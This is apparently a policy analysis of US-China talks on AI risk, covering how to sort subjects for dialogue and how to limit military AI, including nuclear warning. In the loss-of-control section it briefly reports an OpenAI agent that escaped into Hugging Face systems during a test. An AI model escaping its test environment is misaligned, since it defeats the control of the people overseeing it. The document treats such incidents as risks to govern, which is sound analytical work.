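| Question | Start with | Finish with | Who must attend | Realistic result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does a term such as "loss of control" mean to each side? | Track 2 | Track 1 | Scholars, engineers, interpreters | A bilingual glossary that officials adopt |
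| Which subjects should be closed areas? | Track 1.5 | Track 1 | Policy officials, security lawyers, outside experts | A short written list |
| How does each country test models before release? | Track 2 | Track 1, between technical agencies | Model testers, with one senior official | An exchange of methods, without model secrets |
| Which acts should both sides prohibit? | Track 2 | Track 1, leaders | Lawyers, military officers, scientists | One agreed text in both languages |
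| How should crews respond to the other side's AI-guided craft? | Track 1, military working groups | Track 1, defence ministries | Serving officers | A confidence-building measure, such as notice of exercises |
| Is an AI incident happening now? | Track 1, incident channel | Track 1, incident channel | Duty officers with authority to act | A fast warning |
| Should chip controls change? | Track 1, trade talks | Track 1, leaders | Trade and commerce officials | A bargain or a refusal, kept apart from safety work |
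| What could go wrong in five years? | Track 2 | Track 1.5 | Scientists, company experts, planners | Scenarios that officials can use in exercises |

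## Sorting subjects into closed, limited and open

Officials need a way to decide which subjects belong on a short list of closed areas. If each ministry names whatever makes it nervous, the list will be long and the delegates will have little left to discuss. Three groups work better than two: closed, limited to agreed principles, and open to exchange. A list divided only into closed and open subjects has no place for a proposal like Colin Kahl's, that the two militaries exchange their principles for testing AI but not their code.

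### Three groups and four questions

On a closed subject, delegates neither ask for information nor offer it. On a limited subject, they may negotiate principles, such as who must approve an attack, but they do not describe their own systems or data. On an open subject, they may exchange methods and results, and their scientists may work together. Prohibitions on particular acts are separate from this sorting and can apply to subjects in any of the three groups.

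A subject has to be narrow before anyone can sort it. "Biosecurity" covers both vaccine research and instructions for growing a pathogen, which do not belong in the same category. It helps to write each subject as something delegates would do, such as "compare how chatbots refuse requests for help with pathogens", and then ask four questions about it.

1. Do both sides fear the same harm? The best evidence is what each government tells its own companies and officials, since statements to foreigners cost little. A "no" means that talks would probably lead nowhere, but it does not make the subject secret. Planners can leave it to Track 2 and keep it off the closed list.
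2. Would sharing help the other side's weapons or models? Help can be direct, such as a design, or indirect, such as a test that tells a rival's engineers what to improve.
3. Can delegates discuss it from public material? If published papers, laws and company reports are enough for a useful conversation, nobody needs to bring anything else.
4. Would a leak matter? This question is mainly about third parties. A test question about pathogens might teach neither government anything new and still help a terrorist.

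A subject is open if the two sides fear the same harm, sharing would not help a rival, and a leak would do little damage. It is limited if sharing or a leak could do harm, but public material is enough for agreeing on a principle. It is closed if delegates could say nothing useful without drawing on material they must protect.

Each government would sort the subjects on its own, and the two would then compare their choices without having to give reasons. Where they differ, the stricter category would apply, because neither side can make the other talk, and they would set a date to look at the subject again. Either side could use this rule to close more and more subjects, so a separate check is needed. A request to close a subject also reveals information. If Beijing asked to close "AI for finding submarines", American analysts would want to know why. Drafters can partly avoid this by sorting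 narrow subjects in private and publishing the closed areas under broader names, although a broad name also closes some harmless subjects.

### What researchers have measured

Three groups of researchers have tried to rank subjects for US-China work on AI, and each addressed a different part of the problem.

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for shared concerns in 44 documents they collected in April 2024. Thirty were Chinese and 14 American, and they included regulations, technical standards, company white papers and reports on new models. The team left out international declarations because it wanted to know what each country tells its own people. Bilingual researchers read the documents line by line, pulled out 430 passages and labelled each by the risk or governance method it dealt with. Two authors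 then graded the overlap on each topic as strong if most or all of the material agreed, moderate if there were important differences, and weak if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings.

Agreement was strong on only four topics: openness towards users, reliability, the use of AI to improve safety, and consultation with outside groups. It was moderate on topics including bias, cybersecurity, explainability, dangerous capabilities, model evaluations and outside audits, and weak on others, including privacy, liability, and controls on data and computing power. The two countries therefore agree most about fairly harmless subjects, and Siddiqui and colleagues warn that common ground is not necessarily where dialogue would be most valuable.

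"Dangerous capabilities" was graded moderate overall, but the overlap on chemical and biological weapons was closer than that. Even there, the two sides did not see quite the same problem. A Chinese safety standard mentioned the use of AI to make such weapons in 2024, but a later draft dropped the reference. A state-linked Chinese institute tested models for hazardous chemicals as part of content security, alongside gambling and pornography. The question in American documents was how much a model would add to what a would-be attacker could already find on the internet. The two delegations could easily agree to discuss "chemical risks" and then arrive with different material, the Chinese with a list of banned outputs and the Americans with a study of weapons-building.

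The American half of this evidence is out of date. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from executive-branch documents, many of them from Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump has since rescinded. Chinese official language has changed too. Xi told the World AI Conference in July 2026 that countries should ensure AI is "always under human control". The method is worth repeating with current documents, and a small bilingual team could probably do that in a few weeks.

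*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines the risks of cooperating on four kinds of technical work. Verification means checking a claim, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. Protocols are written procedures and best practices, infrastructure is shared software or computers, and evaluations are tests of what a model can do. For each kind, the paper considers whether cooperation would push forward the most advanced AI everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give a partner an opening to do harm.

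They rated protocols as minimal for all four risks. Verification was minimal for the two risks that concern capabilities, and minimal to moderate for the other two. Infrastructure and evaluations were both rated moderate, the highest rating given, for exposing sensitive information, and infrastructure was also rated moderate for giving a partner an opportunity to do harm.

The reasons behind the ratings are more useful than the ratings themselves. Evaluators often look for ways to get the best performance out of a model, so sharing their techniques may also show a rival how to improve its own systems. For example, just telling language models to "think step by step" once raised their scores on many tasks. The danger with a verification tool is different. A partner who helps build it could hide a flaw in it and later use the flaw to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing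 such tools in the open and paying people who find flaws.

These are the judgements of 22 authors, none of whom listed a Chinese affiliation, and they did not survey anyone. A Chinese reviewer might well rate verification as more dangerous than they did because, as they acknowledge, inspectors in a data centre could learn a good deal about its hardware and security. Reviewers in the country that leads may also worry more about helping a rival. In September 2026, CBS News reported, Trump said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." That is a reasonable objection to sharing models or training techniques, but the United States would not lose its lead by adopting a common form for reporting accidents.

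There is a precedent for sharing safety technology, even for nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. Both countries gained from fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons.

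Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, examined political feasibility by polling two groups for the newsletter ChinaTalk shortly before the September 2026 summit. Seven respondents were former US officials who had taken part in talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other six worked on Track 2 dialogues or AI safety. They gave twelve topics separate scores from 1 to 5 for the chance that official talks would make progress and for the topic's importance in reducing serious risks.

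Both groups thought cooperation valuable, but the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance: nuclear risk, and using new models to find and fix security holes in open-source software. The Track 2 group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. The four topics with the highest combined scores were AI that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, biosecurity controls on models, dangers from non-state actors, and nuclear risk.

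Thirteen people whom Kimmel knew or found through referrals are too few for a reliable ranking. The difference between the two groups probably matters more than the order of the topics. The former officials have watched agreements with China fail, while people in Track 2 have mostly seen discussions go well, so a planner who consults only one group will get a one-sided list. Planners also can't use feasibility to decide how much to disclose. Anyone who obtained a list of unrepaired holes in widely used software could use it to attack systems running that software, so the former officials' second choice belongs in the limited group until the repairs are public.

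The three exercises seem to reach different conclusions about evaluations. Siddiqui and colleagues want governments to discuss tests for dangerous capabilities, and weapons risks came near the top of Kimmel's poll, but Bucknall and colleagues rate evaluations as one of the riskier areas. Much of the difference comes from what each counts as cooperation. Two governments can agree that companies should test whether their models give help with pathogens without seeing each other's test questions, whereas a joint test would probably require them to share questions and give each other access to models. Agreement among the three is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Saad Siddiqui was a lead author of both academic papers and Kimmel took some of the poll's topics from the first.

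### Lists from Tsinghua and from a joint dialogue

Chinese scholars have usually sorted subjects by field rather than by the harm disclosure would do. In January 2024 Wang Yifan and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua, in the article that CSIS translated, separated traditional security, which concerns armed forces, from non-traditional security, such as crime and social problems. On traditional security they sought little more than voluntary openness about each side's position on military AI and talks on preventing crises and arms races, subjects close to the limited group. Their open subjects were domestic governance, ways of identifying AI-generated video and text, joint action against crime and terrorism, and a common text on basic principles.

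They also listed "avoiding the misuse of export control tools", which few American officials would accept as a subject for AI safety talks. Kimmel would leave export controls in the economic channels that already deal with them. Chip controls are better classed as a bargaining matter, since both governments have published their positions and want opposite things.

Wang and Zhu doubted that the major powers would soon agree on arms control for AI in strategic decisions. They noted that Washington had dropped a passage on human control of nuclear launches when it revised its declaration on military AI. Ten months after their article appeared, Biden and Xi affirmed the principle of human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The forecast was sensible at the time, but its failure is a good reason to set a date for reviewing each subject's placement as closed, limited or open.

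In September 2026 Xiao took her three categories from the *International AI Safety Report*. She thought misuse by non-state actors offered the clearest opportunity for early cooperation, beginning with cyber and biological risks. For malfunctions of advanced systems, she proposed a technical working group on testing methods, incident reporting and the responsible release of models. She wrote that systemic risks, such as harm to children and job losses, might be the least politically sensitive and therefore the easiest place to show goodwill. None of these categories is closed, although in 2025 she had asked the governments to define their closed areas.

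Misuse by non-state actors appears near the top of almost every list, because neither government gains if a criminal gang can build a pathogen. Wang and Zhu included it in 2024, both exercises that chose topics for official talks recommended it, and Xiao put it first. There is less agreement on nuclear risk. The former American officials thought it one of the most feasible topics, probably because an agreement already exists, but Xiao's categories leave it out and Wang and Zhu were sceptical.

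Children's safety and education pass all four questions easily, so talks could fill up with them. Kimmel notes that both governments may have reasons "to want to talk but do nothing", such as adding an item to a thin list of summit results. An agenda could include one easy subject for goodwill if it also includes one of the subjects ranked most important.

The only list that Americans and Chinese wrote together came out of a meeting of former officials, scholars and company experts in Beijing in late October 2025. Their joint text, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025), suggests a "civilian-military" classification that would define national security concerns narrowly. The participants meant it for sorting goods, not subjects for dialogue. They wanted quicker approval and customs clearance for civilian shipments of items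 such as rare earths and semiconductors.

The classification would not transfer well to talks. A customs officer can ask who will receive a shipment and what it is for, but a conversation about making image recognition more reliable has no single recipient, and the same knowledge improves both hospital scanners and drones. The experts avoided this problem in their recommendations on AI by naming civilian fields. They proposed joint research on models for healthcare, biotechnology and green technology, and talks on data sets and copyright. They also proposed work on testing methods that each country could use alongside the other's, which they thought more realistic than uniform standards.

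Biotechnology is hard to classify as a single field. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations text lists it among the areas less sensitive for national security. Biden's order on AI, however, required companies to report general models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for models trained on biological sequences. Both positions make sense, since a model that helps to design a medicine is harmless in most uses and alarming in a few. An agreement to cooperate on "biotechnology" would probably fail once American officials reviewed the specific projects.

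### The science agreement as a precedent

The two governments have separated open from closed subjects before, in the US-China Science and Technology Agreement. Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed it on 31 January 1979, weeks after the two countries established diplomatic relations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024), it led to about 30 protocols between agencies and 40 sub-agreements, on subjects from farming to nuclear fusion. The agreement lapsed in August 2024 after two six-month extensions. On 13 December, the two sides signed a protocol renewing it for five years from 27 August.

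Washington got the narrower agreement it wanted. McKenzie (2024) reported for the American Institute of Physics that the State Department said the new version covered only basic research and explicitly excluded work on developing "critical and emerging technologies". *Sino-U.S. Tech Pact Renewed* (Lan, 2024), an article in the Chinese state magazine *Beijing Review*, gave AI as an example of an excluded field and listed climate, oceanography, geology and the collection of influenza and air-quality data among those still covered.

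Both accounts came out before the State Department published the text in April 2025, and people who have since read it describe the exclusion somewhat differently. According to the blog China IPR (2025), the text narrows cooperation to avoid sensitive technologies, requires projects to pass a clearance within the US government, and applies only to work between the two governments. CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete* adds that the focus is now on the hard sciences, whereas earlier versions encouraged work in all fields, including the humanities. Anyone borrowing the wording for an AI understanding should therefore use the published text, not the press statements.

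The agreement thus closes subjects in several ways. It limits the stage of research and who may take part, and a clearance process covers whatever remains. The South China Morning Post reported that American agencies would review current as well as future projects, so a project that has already begun may not continue. Chinese officials have no part in that review. Each government needs a private check like this, but if it is the main way of sorting subjects, the other side learns where the boundary lies only when a proposal is rejected.

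Excluding AI as a technology also shuts out harmless work. As Lan describes the agreement, two government laboratories could not use it to compare methods of detecting cloned voices, although both governments want to stop telephone fraud and much of the research is public. The exclusion also makes some projects hard to classify, such as a climate model that uses machine learning, because the agreement covers climate research but not AI.

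The renewal came less than a month after the two presidents' nuclear understanding. The governments now had a limited subject in AI, while joint technical work on AI remained closed. The two decisions were compatible, but the second left AI researchers outside one of the agreement's protections. The renewed agreement says that neither side should "arbitrarily detain, harass, abuse, or coercively threaten" people, or impose exit bans on them, in connection with cooperation under the agreement. AI researchers are among the people most worried about travelling, but the clause does not help those who travel to discuss AI safety, because their trips are not part of that cooperation.

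The history of the agreement also suggests that a subject's category can become wrong over time. In 2009 the two governments started joint projects on electric vehicles and clean energy, and one research centre eventually involved more than 1,000 people. Officials on both sides praised it. A number of American companies later complained that it had helped Chinese competitors, and in 2017 American patent officials counted more than 400 Chinese patents from projects under the agreement that Chinese parties had commercialised without benefit to the United States. Sorting in 2009 would have put electric cars in the open group, because few people then considered them a strategic industry. Putting a subject in the open group also does not guarantee cooperation. The Congressional Research Service mentions reports that China had withheld influenza strains that American vaccine makers needed, and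 the renewed agreement still covers influenza.

Translation caused another difficulty. The English text makes cooperation subject to each country's "laws and regulations". According to China IPR, the Chinese version replaces "regulations" with a term for lower-level rules, which might let Chinese ministries bring back old restrictions on who owns jointly developed technology. A list of closed subjects will depend even more on individual words, so a lawyer from each side should read the two versions together.

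Some scholars think that narrowing the agreement helped it. A history from UC San Diego says the two governments began with science in 1979 because it was politically safe when their relationship was fragile, and suggests that an agreement that avoids sensitive topics might serve the same purpose now. ECNS's *Shifting tech landscape* (2026), a Chinese state outlet's account from May, offers some evidence for this, reporting that exchanges continued in public health, environmental science and disaster prevention. Those who see the agreement as too narrow can point to August, when Xinhua's *Scientists say U.S. will suffer if White House bars research with China* (2026) relayed a Washington Post report that the White House was moving to restrict federally funded research with China far more tightly. Excluding AI and semiconductors in 2024 had not protected the remaining subjects from the threat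 of new restrictions.

### Six subjects put to the questions

The table applies the four questions to six subjects likely to come up in the talks. The last column gives a starting position for each, though analysts could reasonably argue for a different one on most subjects.

| Subject, as delegates would discuss it | Same harm feared? | Would sharing help a rival? | Public material enough? | Would a leak matter? | Starting group |
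|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse: what companies should test models for | Yes | A little | For principles | Yes, for test questions | Limited |
| AI-enabled fraud: how to trace and label fake voices and video | Yes | No | Yes | Slightly | Open |
| Loss of control: definitions, published incidents, warning signs | Mostly | A little | Yes | Slightly | Open |
| Targeting software: how it picks targets and how it fails | No, each fears the other's | Yes | No | Yes | Closed |
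| Nuclear warning: human checks on a machine's alarm | Yes | Yes, in detail | For principles | Yes | Limited |
| Model theft: how to protect models from criminals | Partly | Somewhat | For general standards | Yes | Limited |

The Track 2 participants in Kimmel's poll would probably argue for putting biological misuse in the open group, because the danger is great and neither government gains from secrecy about it. A weapons specialist would answer that even a description of which test questions a model failed could guide an attacker, and might want the whole subject closed. Kimmel recommends a working group that starts with exchanges of information that require little of either side and goes further once these have worked. This would in effect make biological misuse a limited subject with a review date.

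Fraud is the easiest of the six subjects, as long as it does not extend to political content. Xiao groups it with deepfakes and AI-generated disinformation, and Wang and Zhu wanted joint action against crime partly to protect "political stability". An American official who agreed to help trace a scammer's cloned voice could then be asked to help trace a dissident's video, which takes largely the same tools. Drafters can prevent this dispute by defining fraud as deception for money and leaving political content out of the text.

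Views on how openly to discuss loss of control differ more by profession than by nationality. Scientists want the subject open and can draw on public cases. Xiao describes one in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped into systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and engineers contained it with help from an open-source model by the Chinese company Z.ai. Company lawyers are more careful because discussing warning signs soon leads to what a company has seen in its unreleased models. Some safety techniques also make models more useful. Training a model on human ratings of its answers, for example, improves both its behaviour and its performance. A sensible division keeps definitions and published incidents open and treats results from unreleased models as closed, or as limited if the companies agree. The experts who met in Beijing in 2025 wanted leading laboratories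 and safety specialists to hold this discussion away from the pressures of the bilateral relationship.

Few people on either side would argue for exchanging information on how targeting software works. People disagree about whether its use can be a limited subject, as part of the wider dispute about military AI. Sorting helps a little by making how the software picks targets and who approves the strike separate subjects. Delegates can discuss approval using published doctrine, and the Shenzhen understanding that Bessent described already deals with it. Wang and Zhu's idea of voluntary openness about positions would also fit under approval.

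There are arguments both for closing nuclear warning and for discussing it. A false alarm is probably the accident that both governments fear most, and the former officials in Kimmel's poll thought nuclear risk a feasible topic. But that topic is broader than warning, and the 2024 understanding covers the decision to use a weapon, not the sensors and software that alert leaders to an attack. An air force officer might want warning closed, since even a statement that two people check every alarm could reveal roughly how long the check takes. Others would reply that a promise about the final decision means little if the leader making it has only a machine's report of what is happening. The limited group suits both concerns if the delegates discuss only one principle, for example that a person must confirm an alarm from a second source, and neither side describes its sources.

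Model theft is the hardest subject to place because the name covers two different things. The first is the theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Both countries' documents express concern about this, and neither government wants criminals to have the weights. Bucknall and colleagues see room for common security standards, as long as each company keeps its actual defences to itself. The second is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. The United States accuses Chinese companies of doing this, and each side thinks the other is the problem, so discussing technical standards will not settle the dispute.

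Theft by the other side is therefore better handled as a possible prohibited act, though the precedent is discouraging. During Xi's state visit in 2015, the two governments agreed not to conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets through computer networks to help their companies. The promise did not last long. In Kimmel's view, it was unenforceable because it depended on intent, which neither government trusts the other to judge. Negotiators who try again would do better to prohibit acts that both sides can observe, such as opening thousands of false accounts to copy a model's answers, regardless of motive.

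## Setting limits on military AI

The workings of targeting software would be off limits in the talks, but the two sides could agree on a few principles for nuclear warning. Negotiators still have to decide whether to raise military AI now, when neither side will describe its systems, or wait until relations improve.

### Talk now or wait

On 14 May 2026, the day of the Beijing summit, Sun advised the two governments to deepen the principles they already share on military matters and not to rush into substantive military talks or technical cooperation. He cited the lack of trust and verification that keeps both sides from opening up about nuclear forces, and saw much more room for cooperation on civilian subjects.

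Ten days earlier, Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler of CNAS had called military AI "the most tractable issue" on the agenda. They saw the other issues as harder because distrust over COVID-19 and over Beijing's surveillance of dissidents complicates any talks on misuse, American and Chinese companies compete for the same markets, and the two political systems respond differently to social disruption. But neither government wants a war that starts by accident. Stokes and Remler proposed that working-level experts start with the nuclear question, where they could settle in concrete terms what human control requires, and that the talks then expand to conventional weapons. Officers could discuss, for example, what should happen when one country's autonomous drone ship collides with the other's, or when an AI system launches a cyberattack on the wrong target.

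Stokes and Remler expected critics in Washington to object that talks accommodate Beijing, and they reply that diplomacy can also deliver firm warnings. Other critics fear that a deal would bind only the Americans, and Stokes and Remler concede that China has a poor record of keeping promises, including its 2015 promise on cyber theft. But Washington already has a published policy on military AI, and 54 other countries support an international version of it, so American diplomats would mostly be explaining existing principles. The United States would therefore lose little by making a promise, but China might still break its own.

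Chinese officials have their own reasons to doubt the talks. CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023) recommended negotiating confidence-building measures with China, and in the same list urged "bold action to constrain China's progress in AI for military and repressive purposes". Officials in Beijing may well wonder which of these aims the talks would serve.

Sun is less opposed to the subject than his advice in May suggests. Chen and Chen report in *Chinese and US experts agree* that, at an earlier forum in Hong Kong, he named regulating military AI as possible common ground. He also wants experts to go through nuclear decisions step by step, which is close to what CNAS has in mind. The remaining disagreement is mostly about who should begin. Sun would give the hard questions to scholars and retired officers, while Stokes and Remler would have the two presidents order their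 militaries to take them up.

The kind of limit also matters, because officers can negotiate some limits without knowing how the systems work. If an uncrewed boat shadows a foreign destroyer, for example, how its software recognises the destroyer, when it makes mistakes and what jams its radio link all belong in a closed area. But officers do not need those facts to negotiate the rule "no uncrewed boat may fire in peacetime unless a person orders that shot". In his reply to Sisson, Colin Kahl suggested a pledge of this sort for air intercepts and the shadowing of ships, with a person's explicit approval for any use of weapons.

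Other limits cannot work this way. A ban on targeting systems that misidentify more than two percent of targets would require each side to show the other its test results. One of the questions used to sort subjects, whether public material is enough, is also a useful check on a draft limit. If a delegate could explain the limit from her own government's published rules, it can apply to a subject that is otherwise closed. Sun's caution is justified for limits that depend on undisclosed facts about a weapon, and CNAS's optimism is justified for limits on conduct.

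### The nuclear understanding of 2024

The two governments already have one limit on military AI. According to the White House, Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" in Lima on 16 November 2024. China's foreign ministry published a matching sentence. Both governments also said that the two countries should weigh the risks of military AI and develop it prudently and responsibly.

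Washington did not have to give up anything it had planned to keep. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI powered nukes* reports that a national security memorandum issued the month before had already prohibited using AI to get around existing launch procedures. Beijing had resisted a public declaration until the 90-minute meeting. Kahl later said in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025) that the Track 2 participants had also found they agreed on the principle.

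The understanding is a political commitment without a joint signed document, but each government recorded it in the same words, so diplomats from either country can quote it to the other. Anyone citing it should check the date, since *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (Qi, 2026) places it in December.

The sentence does not cover the sensors and software that warn of an attack, or the advice that reaches the president. It also does not define control, so a leader who had two minutes to accept or reject a machine's recommendation would arguably satisfy it.

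### The Shenzhen understanding of 2026

The understanding on military decisions that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 would go much further if both sides hold to it. The public knows of it mainly through Bessent, who described it on CNBC the next day. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview he rephrased this as "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

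Legally, these would be three different rules. "Any military decisions" would cover a program that schedules truck repairs. "Major military actions" would leave out most peacetime encounters between ships and aircraft, although accidental crises are likely to begin with such small encounters. Qi warns that a fast, software-driven battlefield could turn an isolated incident into a confrontation that commanders cannot contain. A rule about launching an operation is narrower still. Once a general had approved an air campaign, it would allow software to choose every target.

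"Involved" is the weakest word in all three versions, and American policy uses a more demanding phrase. According to Qi, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Chinese officials prefer "human control". A commander can exercise judgement by deciding when and where to switch on an automatic defence that then fires by itself, while "control" suggests that she can still stop it. If negotiators write "involved" because both sides can accept it, they will postpone this argument and may have it again after an accident.

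According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government had explained by 28 November how the arrangement would operate. Trump does not appear to have tried to explain it. HuffPost's Greek edition (2026), drawing on Reuters, reports that he told NBC both leaders thought at least minimal guardrails were a good thing. When asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not gone into definitions. UDN reports that he also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted to regulate AI for safety and would work together on sensible rules, but neither remark, as reported, mentions weapons.

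### What Beijing has confirmed

Beijing has confirmed the general principle but apparently not the military promise. The line about human control in Xinhua's Chinese readout of the Shenzhen meeting is not evidence of a new agreement, because it is close to what Xi said in Washington two months earlier, according to Xinhua's readout of the September talks. The Shenzhen readout also translates Trump's term literally, as *chaoji zhineng*, but uses the ordinary term for Xi's remarks, so a Chinese officer could reasonably wonder whether the presidents were discussing the same technology.

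At the monthly briefing of China's Ministry of National Defense on 26 November, a reporter asked whether China would welcome a visit by the American defence secretary after the Shenzhen meeting. According to the ministry's transcript, *2026年11月国防部例行记者会文字实录* (2026), the spokesman, Senior Colonel Chen Xi, did not mention AI in his answer, saying that the two militaries were in regular contact and that China would help carry out the leaders' "important consensus".

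On 11 March 2026, Chinese defense ministry spokesman Jiang Bin said that people must come first in military uses of AI and that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). He was answering a question about reports that the US Department of War had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI, so the statement was partly a criticism of Washington. US negotiators can still ask Beijing to repeat it in a joint text.

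There are at least two possible explanations for the silence after Shenzhen. Bessent may have taken Xi's general remark about human control to cover the military, where the American side most wanted it. Or Xi may have agreed at the meeting, and Chinese officials may not want to publish the promise until the People's Liberation Army has worked out what it would mean. The May summit gives some support to the first explanation. According to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*, the White House announced that the presidents had agreed that Iran cannot have a nuclear weapon and had confirmed a shared goal of denuclearising North Korea. Chinese statements affirmed neither.

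The danger to baseline stability is that an American captain might assume a person is in charge of every Chinese drone because the treasury secretary said so on television, when no Chinese commander has been ordered to ensure this. The military working groups could settle the matter quickly if an American officer asked whether the Chinese navy had issued instructions reflecting the Shenzhen understanding and offered the same information in return. Neither side would have to show its instructions.

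### Ranking crises by how they start

Even if both sides confirmed the promise, they would still have to choose which situations to regulate first. Melanie Sisson offers a method for choosing in a joint publication that includes replies from Kahl, Sun and Xiao. She describes an AI-powered military crisis as an interaction between states that passes through four phases: initiation, action, effect and response.

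A crisis starts with either a technical failure or a government's use of a system. Sisson lists three kinds of failure: a model error that engineers can identify, a model error that they cannot identify (including malicious behaviour by the model), and natural distortion of a signal, for example by conditions in space. There are four kinds of government use, because a government can either disrupt or destroy something, and can do so either deliberately or through an accident or unauthorised act.

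When an AI-enabled military system acts, the other state sees only the action, not its cause. If a drone boat hits a destroyer, the destroyer's captain cannot tell whether the model failed, a solar storm confused the boat's navigation or somebody ordered the collision. The effects may include deaths, damage to civilian infrastructure or lost military equipment. In response, the injured state may repair the damage, engage the forces it blames or retaliate. Any AI-enabled systems it uses to respond can also fail, restarting the cycle. Sisson uses "governance" for measures that make crises less likely and "preparedness" for measures that limit the harm once a crisis has begun.

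Sisson then compares three ways of ranking these dangers. The usual one multiplies the probability of an event by its seriousness, but there is no accepted way to estimate the probability. Another counts the foreseeable scenarios in which a category of system could cause a crisis, although some scenarios cannot be foreseen. The third ranks capabilities by how soon they will be ready for military use, an estimate that planners must keep updating. With any of the three, governments can put harm to civilians first or choose another priority. She thinks there is no basis for trusting one method more than the others.

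The choice changes the agenda, as three invented cases show. The entries are rough judgements, and a naval officer might well disagree with some.

| Case | How it begins | Harm if it goes badly | Foreseeable scenarios | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An uncrewed boat rams a warship | Failure of the boat's software | A few deaths, then possible retaliation | Many | In service now |
| A cyber tool shuts down a city's power grid instead of a military network | Accidental disruption | Serious for civilians | Many | Probably now |
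| Warning software reports missiles that do not exist | Failure or a distorted signal | Catastrophic | Few | Uncertain |

Officials would start with the false warning if they ranked the cases by severity, but with the boat if they ranked them by number of scenarios or readiness. Naval officers already have a forum where they could discuss the boat at their next meeting. According to China's defence ministry, the officers who met in Shanghai in November agreed on topics for their 2027 working groups.

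Sun's reply to Sisson accepts the four phases but doubts the rankings. He thinks probability cannot be calculated because there are too few data on real military failures. He considers readiness the most practical measure, although it could miss an immature technology that suddenly comes into use. He therefore favours having governments begin with systems close to deployment while monitoring the rest. He also proposes logs that separate errors people can explain, such as a disconnected sensor, from decisions that departed sharply from what a system's operators expected. The armed forces are unlikely to hand over such logs, but they could agree on the categories, which is close to Kahl's idea of a shared list of types of failure.

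His larger objection is that crises seldom come from machines alone, but grow from misreadings between several actors. He thinks that even a very good ranking will not bring stability without political trust and legal norms. Xiao Qian was more welcoming and saw a technical discussion of risk as a constructive place to begin, because it can reduce misperceptions without requiring either side to trust the other first. Sisson agreed that her model leaves out the technical detail and the politics, but said she built it to organise discussion, not to predict events.

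That is a fair defence, and it suggests a way to use the method. Each delegation could rank the same ten cases privately, exchange only the order, and then discuss the cases they ranked differently. However, because Sisson defines a crisis as an interaction between states, the method could give little weight to a mistaken strike on civilians in a war that has already started, even though her purpose was to protect civilians.

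### Extending the nuclear pledge

Sun proposes widening the 2024 understanding and making it more detailed. To widen it, Washington and Beijing could encourage Britain, France and Russia to adopt the same principle and take it to the United Nations. In the webinar where Kahl spoke, Chris Meserole, who helped start the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, gave a historical reason for starting with two countries. He said that useful rules on nuclear proliferation emerged between two powers first and then spread.

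Britain and France already share the American commitment to human control, so Russia's agreement would add the most. The timing may be favourable, since UDN reports that starting three-way nuclear talks was one of Trump's priorities on the Asian trip. Trump admitted that it is very hard to ask a country with thousands of warheads to give up half of them. A promise about human control would not require anyone to give up warheads, and could be an early result for talks that will otherwise produce little for years.

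Sun also wants to extend the principle to other strategic systems with "high deterrence potential", and leaves the definition to Track 2. The case for this comes from his reply to Sisson, where he points out that the same missiles, bombers and communication satellites often serve both nuclear and conventional missions. A country that detects the launch of a dual-purpose missile cannot tell which warhead it carries, so a machine's decision to fire one with a conventional warhead could start a nuclear crisis.

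The same overlap makes the extension hard to limit. If the pledge covers every missile that could carry a nuclear warhead, it will affect much of both countries' conventional war planning, and both armed forces will object. Missile defence is a harder case, because crews may have only seconds to respond to an incoming missile and already rely on automatic modes. A workable extension would probably cover long-range strikes on another nuclear power's territory and exclude defensive fire. Drafters could define it by target rather than by type of weapon, so that neither government has to disclose what each missile carries.

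### Human control along the nuclear chain

Sun suggests making the pledge more detailed by breaking nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into deployment and decision-making steps and looking for the risks in each. For example, during a dispute over Taiwan, one country's satellites might detect bursts of heat that could be missile launches. The sequence below is simplified because neither country publishes the details of its own.

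#### Sensor

Software has to sort the heat signals because nobody can watch every pixel. Human control at this step means that people decide in advance what counts as a possible launch, test the software against past false alarms and approve each update before it goes into service. The system should also keep the raw signal so that an analyst can check it. Outside interference is another danger, because officers who suspect an intruder in their network may read a blank screen as preparation for an attack. Kahl's proposed pledge that neither side will use AI to interfere with the other's NC3 would address this danger without requiring either side to describe its sensors.

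#### Warning

The principle that a person must confirm an alarm from a second source also applies when a program combines the signals and reports a probable attack. The two sides could also require the program to show which signals its conclusion depends on, so that the officer on duty can question them.

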